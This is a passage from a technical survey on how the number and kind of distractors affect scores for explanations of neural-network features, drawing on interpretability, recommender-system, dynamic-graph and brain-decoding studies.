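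Later brain-imaging work also reports how accuracy changes with pool size. In *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, accuracy was about 38 percent with 45 candidate photographs and 29 percent with 200, while chance fell from 2.2 to 0.5 percent. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, study the same problem in privacy research, where a system that recognises people in a small test may fail on a whole population. They use a two-parameter model of the share of people correctly identified.

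All these forecasts assume that the larger pool comes from the same source as the smaller one. Accuracy with random features is a poor guide to accuracy with features chosen because they resemble the target. A researcher can at least check a forecast by using half the candidates in the largest available pool to predict the score for the whole pool. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of check to choose the shape of their curve.

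### Pools that are too small or too large

Scores cannot separate a good explanation from a better one when nearly every target comes first (a ceiling) or almost none do (a floor). For two explainers whose descriptions win 99.9 and 99.8 percent of pairs on every feature, the last column gives the number of trials per explainer needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

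| Distractors | Better explainer | Other explainer | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.1% | 98.2% | about 2,600 |
| 99 | 90.6% | 82.0% | about 250 |
| 999 | 36.8% | 13.5% | about 50 |
| 9,999 | 0.005% | 0.000% | over 100,000 |

Real features vary in difficulty, which blurs both the ceiling and the floor, but ceilings still occur in practice. Hidasi and Czapp compared two recommenders on data from an online shop. In the full ranking, the better one's recall at 20 was 14.3 percent higher than the other's. With only 100 random products as distractors, it was 1.5 percent higher.

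The ten-candidate test of Lek and colleagues is probably close to its ceiling too, since all four autoencoders scored between 96.6 and 99.0 percent. If every trial were equally hard and the judge scored each continuation separately, the scores would fall to between roughly 68 and 90 percent with 100 candidates. If the errors came from a few trials that the judge would almost always fail, adding candidates would hardly change the scores. The ten-candidate scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

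Scores near the floor are harder to interpret than scores near the ceiling. A large pool drawn from a dictionary of features will often include near-duplicates of the target, so even a perfect description may fail to rank the target first. Recall at 10 or the mean reciprocal rank can still show differences in such a pool, because a target ranked close to first raises these scores.

### When the judge reads the whole list

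The calculations so far assume that a candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates. Zheng and colleagues call a classifier with this property marginal. For example, an encoding model that compares vectors computes the same similarity between "mentions of rivers" and the river feature whether the pool holds five candidates or 5,000.

A language model that reads all the candidates in one prompt and names the best can judge the same candidate differently when others are added. A longer list gives it more text to keep track of, and it may overlook a candidate or favour one because of its position. Accuracy can then fall faster than the sampling formula predicts, even if the new distractors are easy to reject. A longer list can also help, because the other candidates show which distinctions matter. For example, if the list includes lakes and canals as well as rivers, the model may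 look for flowing water. The formula therefore can't convert this kind of model's score from one pool size to another.

Researchers can measure how much a longer list hinders the judge by adding candidates that no judge would choose on their merits. If the judge finds the river feature among five candidates but misses it after 95 features for legal terms are added, the drop is due to the length of the list, not the quality of the description. Asking the judge to rate each candidate in a separate prompt avoids the problem, but it takes one call per candidate, and a coarse scale such as 1 to 10 will produce more ties as the pool grows.

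### When several candidates are correct

In detection, the number of distractors affects the score differently, by setting the share of texts that activate the feature. Suppose a judge with a given description accepts 90 percent of activating texts (its sensitivity) and rejects 95 percent of the others (its specificity). If p is the share of activating texts in the set, then precision, the share of accepted texts that activate the feature, is 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)).

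| Activating texts in the set | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 4 in 14 | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 92.5% |

If 100 of 100,000 texts were activating, the judge would accept 90 of them and 4,995 non-activating texts. Neither balanced accuracy nor the win rate over correct-incorrect pairs reflects that most accepted texts are non-activating, because neither depends on how common each kind of text is.

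The low shares are realistic. In the largest autoencoder of Paulo and colleagues, the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 4,000. Even if no two of its active tokens fell in the same text, fewer than one 32-token text in 130 would contain one. A balanced test can still be useful for comparing descriptions, but its precision is a poor guide to the results of using a description to search ordinary text for the feature.

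A small test can't show that a judge's false-acceptance rate is low enough. If a judge correctly rejects all 20 non-activating texts in a test, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a feature active in one text in a thousand, 50 percent precision at 90 percent sensitivity requires a false-acceptance rate below 0.1 percent. Showing this for a single feature would take about 3,300 random non-activating texts, with no errors.

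*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) shows how OpenAI's early simulation scores for GPT-2 XL missed such errors. Each neuron was tested on ten texts, five with its strongest activations and five random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation also covers "2001", five random texts will almost never include "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years. For 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the researchers wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation and collected others on which the neuron fired. The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

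### Sanity checks on the measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 measures give a lower score, as a sound measure should, when an explanation is too narrow or too broad. Both tests start from a neuron with a known concept and labels that mark which inputs show it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, such as "the Danube" for a river neuron. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random wrong ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

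The tests covered neurons and similar units from vision and language models. The table gives the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% |
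| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

A measure passed if it exceeded 90 percent throughout, both on these units and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both activate the unit and show the concept by the number that do either.

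Most failures to detect extra labels happen because the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand and the explanation covers twice as many, precision halves, but specificity drops only from 100 to 99.9 percent and balanced accuracy from 100 to 99.95 percent. In the simulations, every measure except recall could detect extra labels when the neuron fired on more than a tenth of inputs. This weakness of balanced accuracy matters for detection and fuzzing, where Chen and De Schamphelaere and colleagues use it to score explanations.

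Adding random labels only crudely imitates a broad explanation, because an explanation like "bodies of water" wrongly includes lakes rather than random texts. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and found essentially the same results. The test is still easy to pass, since a measure can pass even if its score falls only slightly.

The two correlation rows differ only in their inputs. The top-and-random version used 25 inputs from the most active 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, so it rarely included the wrong extra labels. In a second experiment, the researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Correlation over all inputs reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while the top-and-random version reached 0.66, slightly below recall.

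Having people label every input is expensive. Checking one explanation of one neuron on a collection of 50,000 images would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no image that shows the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) solve this with importance sampling in *Beyond Top Activations*. They use SigLIP, an image-text model, to estimate which images matter most to the correlation, and they show raters those images more often. They then weight each image in inverse proportion to how much it was oversampled, so an image drawn at 50 times its normal rate counts one-fiftieth as much.

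This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Raters also mislabeled about 23 percent of the images they rated, which for a rare concept would produce far more false positives than true positives. To correct for this, the researchers combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of whether the concept was present. This cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. They could then evaluate 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

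The best method, the only one of the five designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two newer methods based on language models, which work from the strongest activations, did no better than simpler ones, partly because their explanations were too specific. Using SigLIP may have biased the results somewhat towards the best method, since it helped both to produce that method's explanations and to interpret the raters' answers.

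## Can the choice of pool change which method wins?

Yes, adding or removing random distractors can reverse the ranking of two methods even when the judge, the targets and the explanations stay the same. Researchers have measured such reversals among recommender systems. The evidence that they also occur with explanations of AI models is indirect.

### A reversal with 10,000 candidates

Suppose two methods describe features from a dictionary of 10,000. With method A's descriptions, the judge always ranks the target 100th. With method B's, it ranks the target first in half of cases and 5,000th in the other half. The table shows each method's top-1 accuracy in random pools, calculated with the sampling formula.

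| Test | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 distractors | 91.4% | 50.1% |
| 99 distractors | 37.2% | 50.0% |
| 999 distractors | 0.003% | 50.0% |
| Full ranking | 0% | 50.0% |

A leads with up to 69 distractors, and B leads from 70 on.

Method A might write "something to do with water" for the river feature and be equally vague about every other feature. Method B might write "mentions of rivers" for one feature and something useless for the next. Few random distractors are related to water, so in a small pool A's vague descriptions are usually enough to identify the right feature, and A scores higher. In a large pool, only an exact description identifies the right feature, which favors B. A is better for a rough overview of what the dictionary contains, and B is better for finding one particular feature if the user can check the result.

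A reversal like this requires the two methods' recall curves to cross. Method B has half its targets in the top 10 while A has none, but A has all its targets in the top 100 while B still has half. If one method's recall were at least as high as the other's at every cut-off, no random pool of any size could reverse their expected order, because a target's expected score never rises as its full rank gets worse. This assumes that the judge scores each candidate separately.

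### Why small pools reward a good average rank

In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, Krichene and Rendle call a measure consistent if sampling preserves the order of any two systems on average over all possible draws of distractors. They show that recall at k, mean reciprocal rank and similar measures are not consistent. Repeating the test with new draws doesn't help, because even the average scores can put two systems in the wrong order.

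Their example has three imaginary recommenders, here called Steady, Split and Mixed. Each ranks five targets among 10,000 items. Steady behaves like method A.

| Recommender | Ranks of the five targets | Mean reciprocal rank, full | Mean reciprocal rank, 99 distractors | Pairwise win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 99.0% |
| Split | 40, 40, 4,482, 8,437, 9,266 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 55.5% |
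| Mixed | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 84.3% |

Mixed is ten times better than Steady and Split in the full ranking, but it is the worst of the three with 99 distractors. From best to worst, the order is Steady, Mixed, Split with fewer than 50 distractors, Steady, Split, Mixed at about 200, and Mixed, Steady, Split at about 500. Only the pairwise win rate gives the same order at every pool size.

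With a single distractor, the target can only come first or second, so any measure has just two possible values and its average depends only on how often the target comes first. The chance of coming first falls by the same amount for each place the target drops in the full ranking. In this case, every measure that gives more credit for first place than for second therefore orders systems by the target's average rank in the full ranking.

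Adding distractors restores the emphasis on the top places only gradually. In a full ranking of 10,000, moving from 100th to first and moving from 5,000th to 4,901st are both improvements of 99 places. With one random distractor, the two improvements raise the expected reciprocal rank equally. With nine, the first raises it about 11 times as much as the second. In the full ranking, the first raises the reciprocal rank about 245,000 times as much.

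Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. One recommender was best in the top ten but weaker at lower ranks, while another rarely ranked a target very low. When they used samples to compute the measures that give most weight to the top ranks, the worst recommender scored highest.

### Correcting the sampled score

Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction scales up the target's rank in the pool before applying the measure. If the target ranks s-th in a pool with K distractors drawn from a collection of N items, its estimated full rank is 1 + (N − 1)(s − 1)/K. With 99 distractors from 10,000 items, second place becomes 102nd and third place becomes 203rd. Averaged over many draws, this estimate equals the true rank.

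However, the correction doesn't change top-1 accuracy. A target that ranks first in the pool still gets an estimated rank of 1, even if it ranks first only because the distractors were easy. Method A therefore keeps its 91 percent in the ten-way test.

A more elaborate correction sets the credit for each place in the pool to minimise the squared bias plus γ times the variance, summed over all possible full ranks. The researcher chooses γ, and a smaller value reduces the bias but makes the score vary more from one draw to the next. At γ = 1, the correction minimises the mean squared error.

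In the ten-way test, γ = 1 gives a target a credit of 0.001 for ranking first and nothing for any other rank. If all full ranks are equally likely, one in 1,000 of the targets that rank first in a pool of ten also ranks first among the 10,000. Setting γ = 1 makes the level of the score more realistic, but it shrinks every method's score by the same factor, so A still leads B.

On MovieLens, both corrections had higher variance than the uncorrected measures but identified the true order of the recommenders more often. Krichene and Rendle still recommend avoiding sampling where possible and otherwise repeating the test with different draws. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* calls recall at small k a blind spot, where estimates from a sample can remain far off, and proposes an adaptive sampling method to reduce the error.

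### Reversals measured in recommender systems

In *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021) trained four neural recommenders on five collections of film, game and product reviews, then tested how well each predicted the last item in a user's history. They measured recall at 10 against every item, against 100 items drawn uniformly, and against 100 items drawn in proportion to their popularity. They averaged the sampled results over 20 draws.

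Four models form six pairs. The table shows how many pairs each kind of sampling ordered differently from the full ranking.

| Dataset | Items | Uniform sampling | Popularity sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 54,542 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Amazon Games | 23,464 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3,416 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| MovieLens 20M | 26,729 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Steam | 13,046 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

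Popularity sampling matched the full ranking less well than uniform sampling did, misordering 14 of the 30 pairs compared with 10, even though popular items are harder to beat than random ones. It also ranked the model BERT4Rec first on all five datasets, as earlier papers had largely reported. In the full ranking, BERT4Rec came first on two datasets and last on two others.

Some of these pairs are close enough that retraining the models might swap them. On Steam, for example, two models had recall of 19.8 and 19.6 percent in the full ranking. Other pairs are further apart. On MovieLens 1M, BERT4Rec scored 16.0 percent in the full ranking, compared with 22.4 percent for the simplest model, but with popular distractors it scored 66.3 percent, compared with 62.8 percent.

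Larger samples usually help, as *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) also found, but Dallmann and colleagues could not identify a safe size. On Amazon Beauty, the order of the methods was still changing when the sample held almost half the items.

Hidasi and Czapp traced such reversals to recall curves that cross. On data from Coveo, a collection of online shopping sessions, one model's recall at 20 was 8.1 percent higher than another's in the full ranking of the shop's 10,868 products, but 4.7 percent lower in a pool of 100 random products. The top 20 of that small pool corresponds roughly to the top 2,000 of the full ranking, where the other model was stronger.

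On Rees46, a larger shop, a lead of 49.5 percent in recall at 1 became a deficit of 1.6 percent. The catalogue has 172,756 products, so even a product ranked 1,000th outranks all 100 randomly chosen products 56 percent of the time.

### Reversals in dynamic graphs

A dynamic graph records interactions over time, such as which songs each listener plays, and a model has to predict the next interaction. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, compared six models on four such datasets. They used each target's rank among all entities to calculate the expected mean reciprocal rank with 20 random distractors, so an unlucky draw cannot explain their results.

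At least one pair of models changed order on three of the four datasets, though most of the 15 pairs kept their order. On the LastFM music data, CRAFT scored higher than DyGFormer with 20 distractors (0.428 against 0.416) but lower in the full ranking (0.064 against 0.081). Some of the other gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Yu and Ha also tested whether CRAFT improves with an added component that counts how often a user has chosen the candidate before. On Wikipedia edits, the component raised the score by 0.004 with 20 distractors and lowered it by 0.027 in the full ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain includes zero, while the one for the loss just excludes it. When they retrained both versions with a different objective, the component helped in both tests. The reversal is therefore uncertain, but the choice of pool still changed the size of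 the effect considerably.

The component's value depends on the distractors because people often choose the same things again. On LastFM, about 82 percent of the true next choices were items the user had chosen before, compared with 12 percent of random candidates. A model can therefore do well against random distractors mainly by preferring anything in the user's history. If the distractors all come from that history, the preference doesn't help when the true choice is a repeat, and it hurts when the true choice is new.

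Yu and Ha show that the best strategy in a sampled test is to rank candidates by p/q, where p is the probability that a candidate is the target and q is the probability of drawing it as a distractor. Under uniform sampling, q is the same for every candidate, so the best order is the same as ranking by p alone. If a test of explanations drew its distractors mostly from features that are often active, a judge would score better by favouring rare features, regardless of the explanation.

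### The case for sampling

All these comparisons treat the full ranking as the truth, but its labels can be wrong. People like many films they have never rated. A full ranking counts all of them as mistakes, while a random sample contains few of them.

Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, tested this argument by simulation. They generated artificial users with fully known tastes, scored recommenders using only some of each user's likes, and compared those scores with the true ones. Over 500 repetitions, the full ranking underestimated every recommender's score. Pools with 1,000 distractors gave scores closer to the true ones, and uniform sampling came closest.

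The recommenders kept their order in all three tests, so the simulation shows that sampling can correct the level of a score, but it doesn't show that sampling can correct a wrong order. On one measure, the error also differed between recommenders, which could reverse the order of recommenders with closer scores. In a separate experiment on real ratings, uniform sampling gave an unfair advantage to recommenders that favour popular items, because most random distractors are unpopular. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand therefore recommend sampling by popularity.

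Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used real judgments as the reference. For MovieLens, these were 51 users' stated interest in a much fuller set of films than people normally rate. They ranked 97 model configurations by these judgments and checked which less demanding test gave the closest ranking.

For the top ten recommendations, the best test used 1,000 distractors weighted by popularity. Its rank correlation with what people said they wanted to watch was 0.29, which means it ordered roughly 65 percent of pairs correctly. The full ranking reached 0.26 with the same settings, a difference well within the margin of error. For the top 100, the full ranking did best, at 0.43. No design was best throughout, and none closely matched people's stated preferences.

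Part of this argument carries over to explanations, because a dictionary can hold near-duplicates of the target that the test counts as wrong answers. Suppose 20 other features among 10,000 fit "mentions of rivers" as well as the target does, and the judge ranks all 21 at the top in random order. The target then comes first only 5 percent of the time in the full ranking. Against 99 random distractors, it comes first 91 percent of the time, which is a fairer score for the description.

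But a small random pool leaves out the lake and canal features along with the extra river features. That also raises the score of a vague description such as "something to do with water", so the test no longer separates the two descriptions. Researchers can also run the model to see which features respond to the same texts, then remove the duplicates from the pool and keep the lake and canal features. Recommender studies usually lack this option.

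The argument hardly applies to detection, where the labels come from running the model. The correction for popularity doesn't transfer directly either, because it adjusts for people mostly rating popular items, whereas researchers can draw their target features at random.

### What has been measured for explanations

Van der Ben and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that explanation scores depend on how researchers run the test. They varied the text corpus, the draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the autoencoder's architecture in all four scores and both models they tested. For the simulation score on the small model Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the architecture for less than 7 percent.

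The ranking of individual features was especially unstable. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance, although average scores barely changed. Someone who picks the "best explained" features from a single run may therefore get a different list the next time.

These results don't show that the candidate pool caused the changes. Each new draw gave the explainer different examples, so the explanations changed along with the texts used to score them. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues always used ten randomly chosen non-activating texts and did not test other numbers or selection rules.

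The results also do not show that one architecture overtakes another. A corpus that lowers every architecture's score by ten points adds a lot of variance but leaves their order unchanged. The statistical model behind the variance figures adds up separate effects for corpus, draw, explainer and architecture, with no term for a corpus that favours one architecture. The figures are a good reason not to compare scores from papers with different pipelines, but they do not show whether a ranking found with one pipeline would reverse with another.

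Other interpretability studies have measured reversals with different causes. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the winner changed because of the scoring rule, not the number or source of the distractors. The study used 80 artificial features with known behaviour and paired each correct explanation with one that swapped strong and medium activation. For the river feature, the wrong version might be that lakes activate it more than rivers do. A scoring rule that uses activation strength ranked the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. Two common kinds of scoring that only distinguish active from inactive ranked the wrong explanation higher more often than the correct one.

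Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the choice of test tokens can change which of two autoencoders scores better, though they measured reconstruction rather than explanations. They trained one autoencoder for GPT-2 normally and another after removing unusually large activations from the training data. On all tokens, the normal one left 0.4 percent of the variance unexplained, while the other did far worse than always guessing the average. On tokens without unusually large activations, the normal one left 9.4 percent unexplained and the other did slightly better, at 9.3 percent. The ranking also reversed in two of the three other models they tested.

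The closest case for explanations is the steering-vector test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues. One method led on text concepts and another on behaviours, but neither gap was statistically significant, and the vectors changed along with the distractors.

No published interpretability study appears to have shown one explanation method overtaking another when only the distractors change. Such reversals are mathematically possible, and the recommender and dynamic-graph studies show that they happen with real systems. It is unknown how often they affect comparisons of explainers, or whether the cues Chen studies, which are left by the construction of the test, also change the ranking of features.

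A direct test would take little compute if the judge is an encoding model that scores each candidate separately. Hidasi and Czapp ranked all 172,756 products for each of about 887,000 recommendations in 205 seconds on one graphics card. Researchers could rank each target against a whole dictionary in the same way, once for each explainer, and check whether the recall curves cross. If the judge is a language model that reads the whole list at once, they would have to run the test at several pool sizes.

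## What makes a distractor hard?

A distractor is hard if it often outscores the target. This depends on the explanation and the judge as well as the distractor. For example, if the target is rivers, lakes are a hard distractor for the explanation "something to do with water", which fits both equally well, but an easy one for "mentions of rivers". If the judge is an encoding model that gives "lakes" and "rivers" nearly the same vector, lakes may be hard for both explanations.

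A hard distractor is useful when a good explanation excludes it and a poor one doesn't. Court rulings don't help compare the two descriptions, because both exclude them. A second river feature doesn't help either, because any accurate description of the first would also fit the second.

### Ways to choose distractors

The table uses the river feature as the target. Each kind of distractor tests a different part of the explanation.

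| Kind of distractor | Example | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Random | court rulings | the broad subject |
| Same subject | lakes, bridges | the particular concept within the subject |
| Same text, different words | a sentence about the Danube with the mark on "Tuesday" | which words activate the feature |
| Similar text | a passage about a canal that leaves the feature inactive | where the concept ends |
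| Neighbouring feature | a text that activates a coastline feature but not the target | what separates the feature from its closest relatives |
| Near-miss activation | a text that activates the feature just below the threshold | how strong a match has to be |
| Edited description | "mentions of rivers, most strongly when dry" | the one detail that the edit changed |
| Errors of other systems | whatever another system mistook for the target | any distinction that real systems miss |

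Researchers need a way to group candidates by subject before they can draw distractors from the same subject, and broad groups make the test nearly as easy as random distractors do. Fuzzing uses distractors that have exactly the same text as a correct candidate. Paulo and colleagues call detection "forgiving" because the judge only has to recognise the kind of text in which a feature is active. A description could pass detection even if it is wrong about which word matters.

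Researchers usually find similar texts by comparing vectors from an embedding model, so what counts as similar depends on that model. Two passages may be close because both are recipes, even if they obviously differ in what the feature responds to. Neighbouring features avoid this problem because they are defined by the autoencoder itself, as features whose directions are close. Delisle and Tan use texts that activate such neighbours in one of their detection tests.

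Editing one claim in a description tests that claim only if the judge has evidence that bears on it. When the false descriptions in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* swapped strong and medium activation, binary detection barely separated them from the correct ones, because both predict activity on the same texts. It favoured the correct description 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A rule that sorted activations into a few levels of strength gave the correct description the higher score for 67 of 80 features.

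### Changing only the distractors

Beňová and colleagues measured difficulty most directly, in an experiment that changed only the source of the distractors. Their main benchmark, SVO-Probes, pairs each caption with a matching photo and a handcrafted distractor, a photo of a scene with a different subject, verb or object.

They used 100 captions and 100 photos as queries and had six image-text models each retrieve the ten best matches for every query from the whole collection. People then marked every retrieved item as right or wrong. The wrong items gave each model two more sets of distractors, one of its own errors and one of errors that only other models had made.

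They repeated the test on SugarCrepe, whose handcrafted distractors are captions with an object, attribute or relation changed. The table gives the range of pairwise win rates across the six models.

| Source of distractors | SVO-Probes, finding the photo | SVO-Probes, finding the caption | SugarCrepe, finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 96–99% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Benchmark designers | 87–95% | 85–96% | 91–98% |
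| Errors of other models | 77–85% | 77–88% | 97–100% |
| The model's own errors | 23–40% | 19–46% | 64–88% |

On SVO-Probes, scores were 6 to 11 points lower when the distractors were other models' errors than when they were handcrafted, and the difference was significant for every model in both directions. The abstract's figures of 85 percent for handcrafted distractors and 77 percent for retrieved ones are the lowest values in their ranges and come from different models.

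One of the captions is "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle." All six models scored the correct photo above the handcrafted distractor, which changed the object, but five scored a wrong photo found by retrieval above the correct one. A designer picks one plausible wrong photo, whereas retrieval searches more than 13,000 photos for the ones the models match most closely to the caption.

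The difficulty of a handcrafted distractor also depends on what the designers changed. Across all of SVO-Probes, the models chose the correct pair 87 to 94 percent of the time when the object differed and 80 to 89 percent when the verb did. On SugarCrepe, they scored 85 to 92 percent for changed objects but only 64 to 79 percent for changed relations. Scores from a pool that varies only the objects may therefore overstate how well a judge can use an explanation of how those objects relate.

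Beňová and colleagues also expressed difficulty as an equivalent number of random distractors. On SVO-Probes, the correct item ranked above all ten distractors taken from other models' errors for 41 to 74 percent of queries. It took between 209 and 431 random distractors to lower the score to the same level.

For photo queries, the gap between handcrafted and retrieved distractors remained at 4 to 8 points when Beňová and colleagues kept only the distractors that all three annotators had rejected, though it was not statistically significant for two of the six models. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because some retrieved items were in fact correct. The gap grew to between 11 and 19 points when they took errors from each model's top three results instead of its top ten.

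### The opposite result on SugarCrepe

On SugarCrepe, the handcrafted captions were harder than other models' errors for all six models, and the difference was significant for four. The retrieved errors were still much harder than random captions, and ten of them lowered accuracy as much as 150 to 740 random captions did.

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the reversal. SugarCrepe's distractors are edits of a correct caption and share most of its words, whereas a handcrafted distractor in SVO-Probes is a separate photo. SugarCrepe's designers also removed distractors that a text-only model could reject. Each SugarCrepe photo has five correct captions, and Beňová and colleagues compared every distractor with the best-scoring of the five. When they compared each distractor only with the caption it was made from, the win rate against handcrafted distractors fell to between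 69 and 80 percent.

The language model o3 judged the retrieved items for SugarCrepe. On a sample that an expert also labelled, it missed about a third of the correct items. Some items counted as errors may therefore be correct, which would make the retrieved set look harder than it is. This bias would make the reversal smaller, so it can't explain the reversal.

Success against handcrafted distractors may not predict success at retrieval, even when the distractors are hard. On SVO-Probes, a model's top-ranked item was correct for 52 to 91 percent of the queries on which the target had outscored every handcrafted distractor, and for 53 to 86 percent of the others. Only 14 to 35 queries per model were in the second group, so the test could have missed a moderate link between the two kinds of success. Designers who call their distractors hard should therefore report how often those distractors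 outscore the target.

### Why a system's own errors make a circular test

The win rates in the table's last row are low mostly because of how the distractors were selected. If the target is outside a model's top ten, every wrong item in that top ten already ranks above it, so the win rate for that query must be zero. This was true of 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and the direction. A test built this way mostly shows again that the model ranked the target low in the full collection.

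Selection also affects distractors taken from other models' errors, but it makes them easier. These items fall outside the scored model's own top ten, so they can't beat a target that is in it. When the target was also outside the top ten, the win rate was 63 to 74 percent against other models' errors and 79 to 91 percent against handcrafted distractors.

Distractors mined from one system can therefore favour another. Qwen3-VL-Embed was the strongest of the six models at retrieving from the full collection, but when it searched for photos, it scored the correct photo above only 40 percent of its own errors. CLIP, a weaker model, scored the correct photo above 77 percent of the errors that only other models had made. If Qwen3-VL-Embed's errors were the distractors for both models, CLIP could score higher.

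Drawing distractors from one explainer's errors can bias a comparison against that explainer. Suppose explainer A describes the river feature as "bodies of water", and the judge picks lakes. Explainer B describes it as "things that flow", and the judge picks traffic. A pool of A's errors contains lakes, ponds and harbours, which fit A's description but not B's, so B scores higher. With a pool of B's errors, such as traffic and electric current, A scores higher.

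Pooling the errors of all the systems being compared gives each system the same distractors. Beňová and colleagues also did this, and win rates on SVO-Probes ranged from 62 to 81 percent. A seventh model tested on that pool would have an advantage, because the pool would include its errors only where another model had made them too.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing distractors from the target's activations before running any explainer. They should also use one model to select the distractors and another to judge them. If the same encoding model finds the texts closest to a description and then scores them, the test is circular again.

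### How many distractors should resemble the target?

The mix of similar and random distractors in a pool changes the score even if the pool size and chance level stay the same. Suppose 50 features in a dictionary of 10,000 are about water, including the target. With the description "something to do with water", the judge ranks 25 of the other 49 above the target. With "mentions of rivers", it ranks two of them above the target. With either description, it ranks no other feature above the target. The table gives the expected top-1 accuracy with nine distractors.

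| Distractors | "Something to do with water" | "Mentions of rivers" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the whole dictionary | 97.8% | 99.8% | 2 points |
| 1 about water, 8 others | 49.0% | 95.9% | 47 points |
| 4 about water, 5 others | 5.0% | 84.2% | 79 points |
| 9 about water | 0.1% | 66.3% | 66 points |

One distractor about water separates the vague description from the precise one far better than nine random distractors do. The gap in accuracy is largest with four distractors about water. With more, the gap shrinks because the precise description keeps losing accuracy while the vague one's accuracy can barely fall further. The pool with the most similar distractors is therefore not always the best for comparing explanations.

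In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) used this kind of calculation to test a model that identifies pictures from brain scans. The model takes a scan of someone looking at a picture and predicts the vector CLIP assigns to that picture. It then ranks 12,819 candidate images by similarity to the prediction. A trial succeeds if the right image is in the top ten, which random guessing would achieve 0.08 percent of the time.

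Success rates ranged from 0.3 to 38.1 percent across seven collections of scans. Limiting the candidates to images from the same collection generally raised these rates, but by very different amounts. The table compares success rates for the full pool with the published averages for individual participants, which seem to come from these smaller pools.

| Collection | Images in its own test set | Top-10 accuracy, own images | Top-10 accuracy, all 12,819 images |
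|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD Moments | 102 | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| BOLD5000 | 113 | 42.3% | 6.6% |
| Generic Object Decoding | 50 | 48.3% | 8.6% |

Adding more than 12,000 distractors made almost no difference for BOLD Moments, which uses short videos, but adding a similar number for BOLD5000 removed most of the successes. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a model may recognise which collection a scan comes from and favour that collection's images. Images from other collections would then be very easy distractors.

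The sampling formula, extended to the top ten places, was applied to random pools of 25 to 10,000 images. Accuracy fell as the pools grew but stayed above chance at every size.

They then held the pool size fixed, at no more than 200 images, and varied the share of similar distractors. They had used CLIP vectors to sort the images into 40 groups, such as portraits, trains and marine life. For each scan, they counted how many images outranked the target within its group and how many outside it. From these counts, they calculated the exact chance of success, without sampling, when 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the distractors came from the target's group.

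They report that average accuracy "declined only moderately" and remained well above chance when every distractor came from the target's group, though they show the size of the decline only in a graph. The result is good evidence that the model recognises more than the broad category, but it doesn't show that the model can tell very similar pictures apart. The groups average about 320 images, and a target still counts as a success if nine distractors score higher.

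### Similar texts as distractors for features

Some researchers now use similar texts in detection. For example, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the activations of two models at once. They compared a language model before and after chat training to find features that the training had added. To score the descriptions, they used ten new texts from each third of a feature's activation range, along with non-activating texts that resembled the activating ones.

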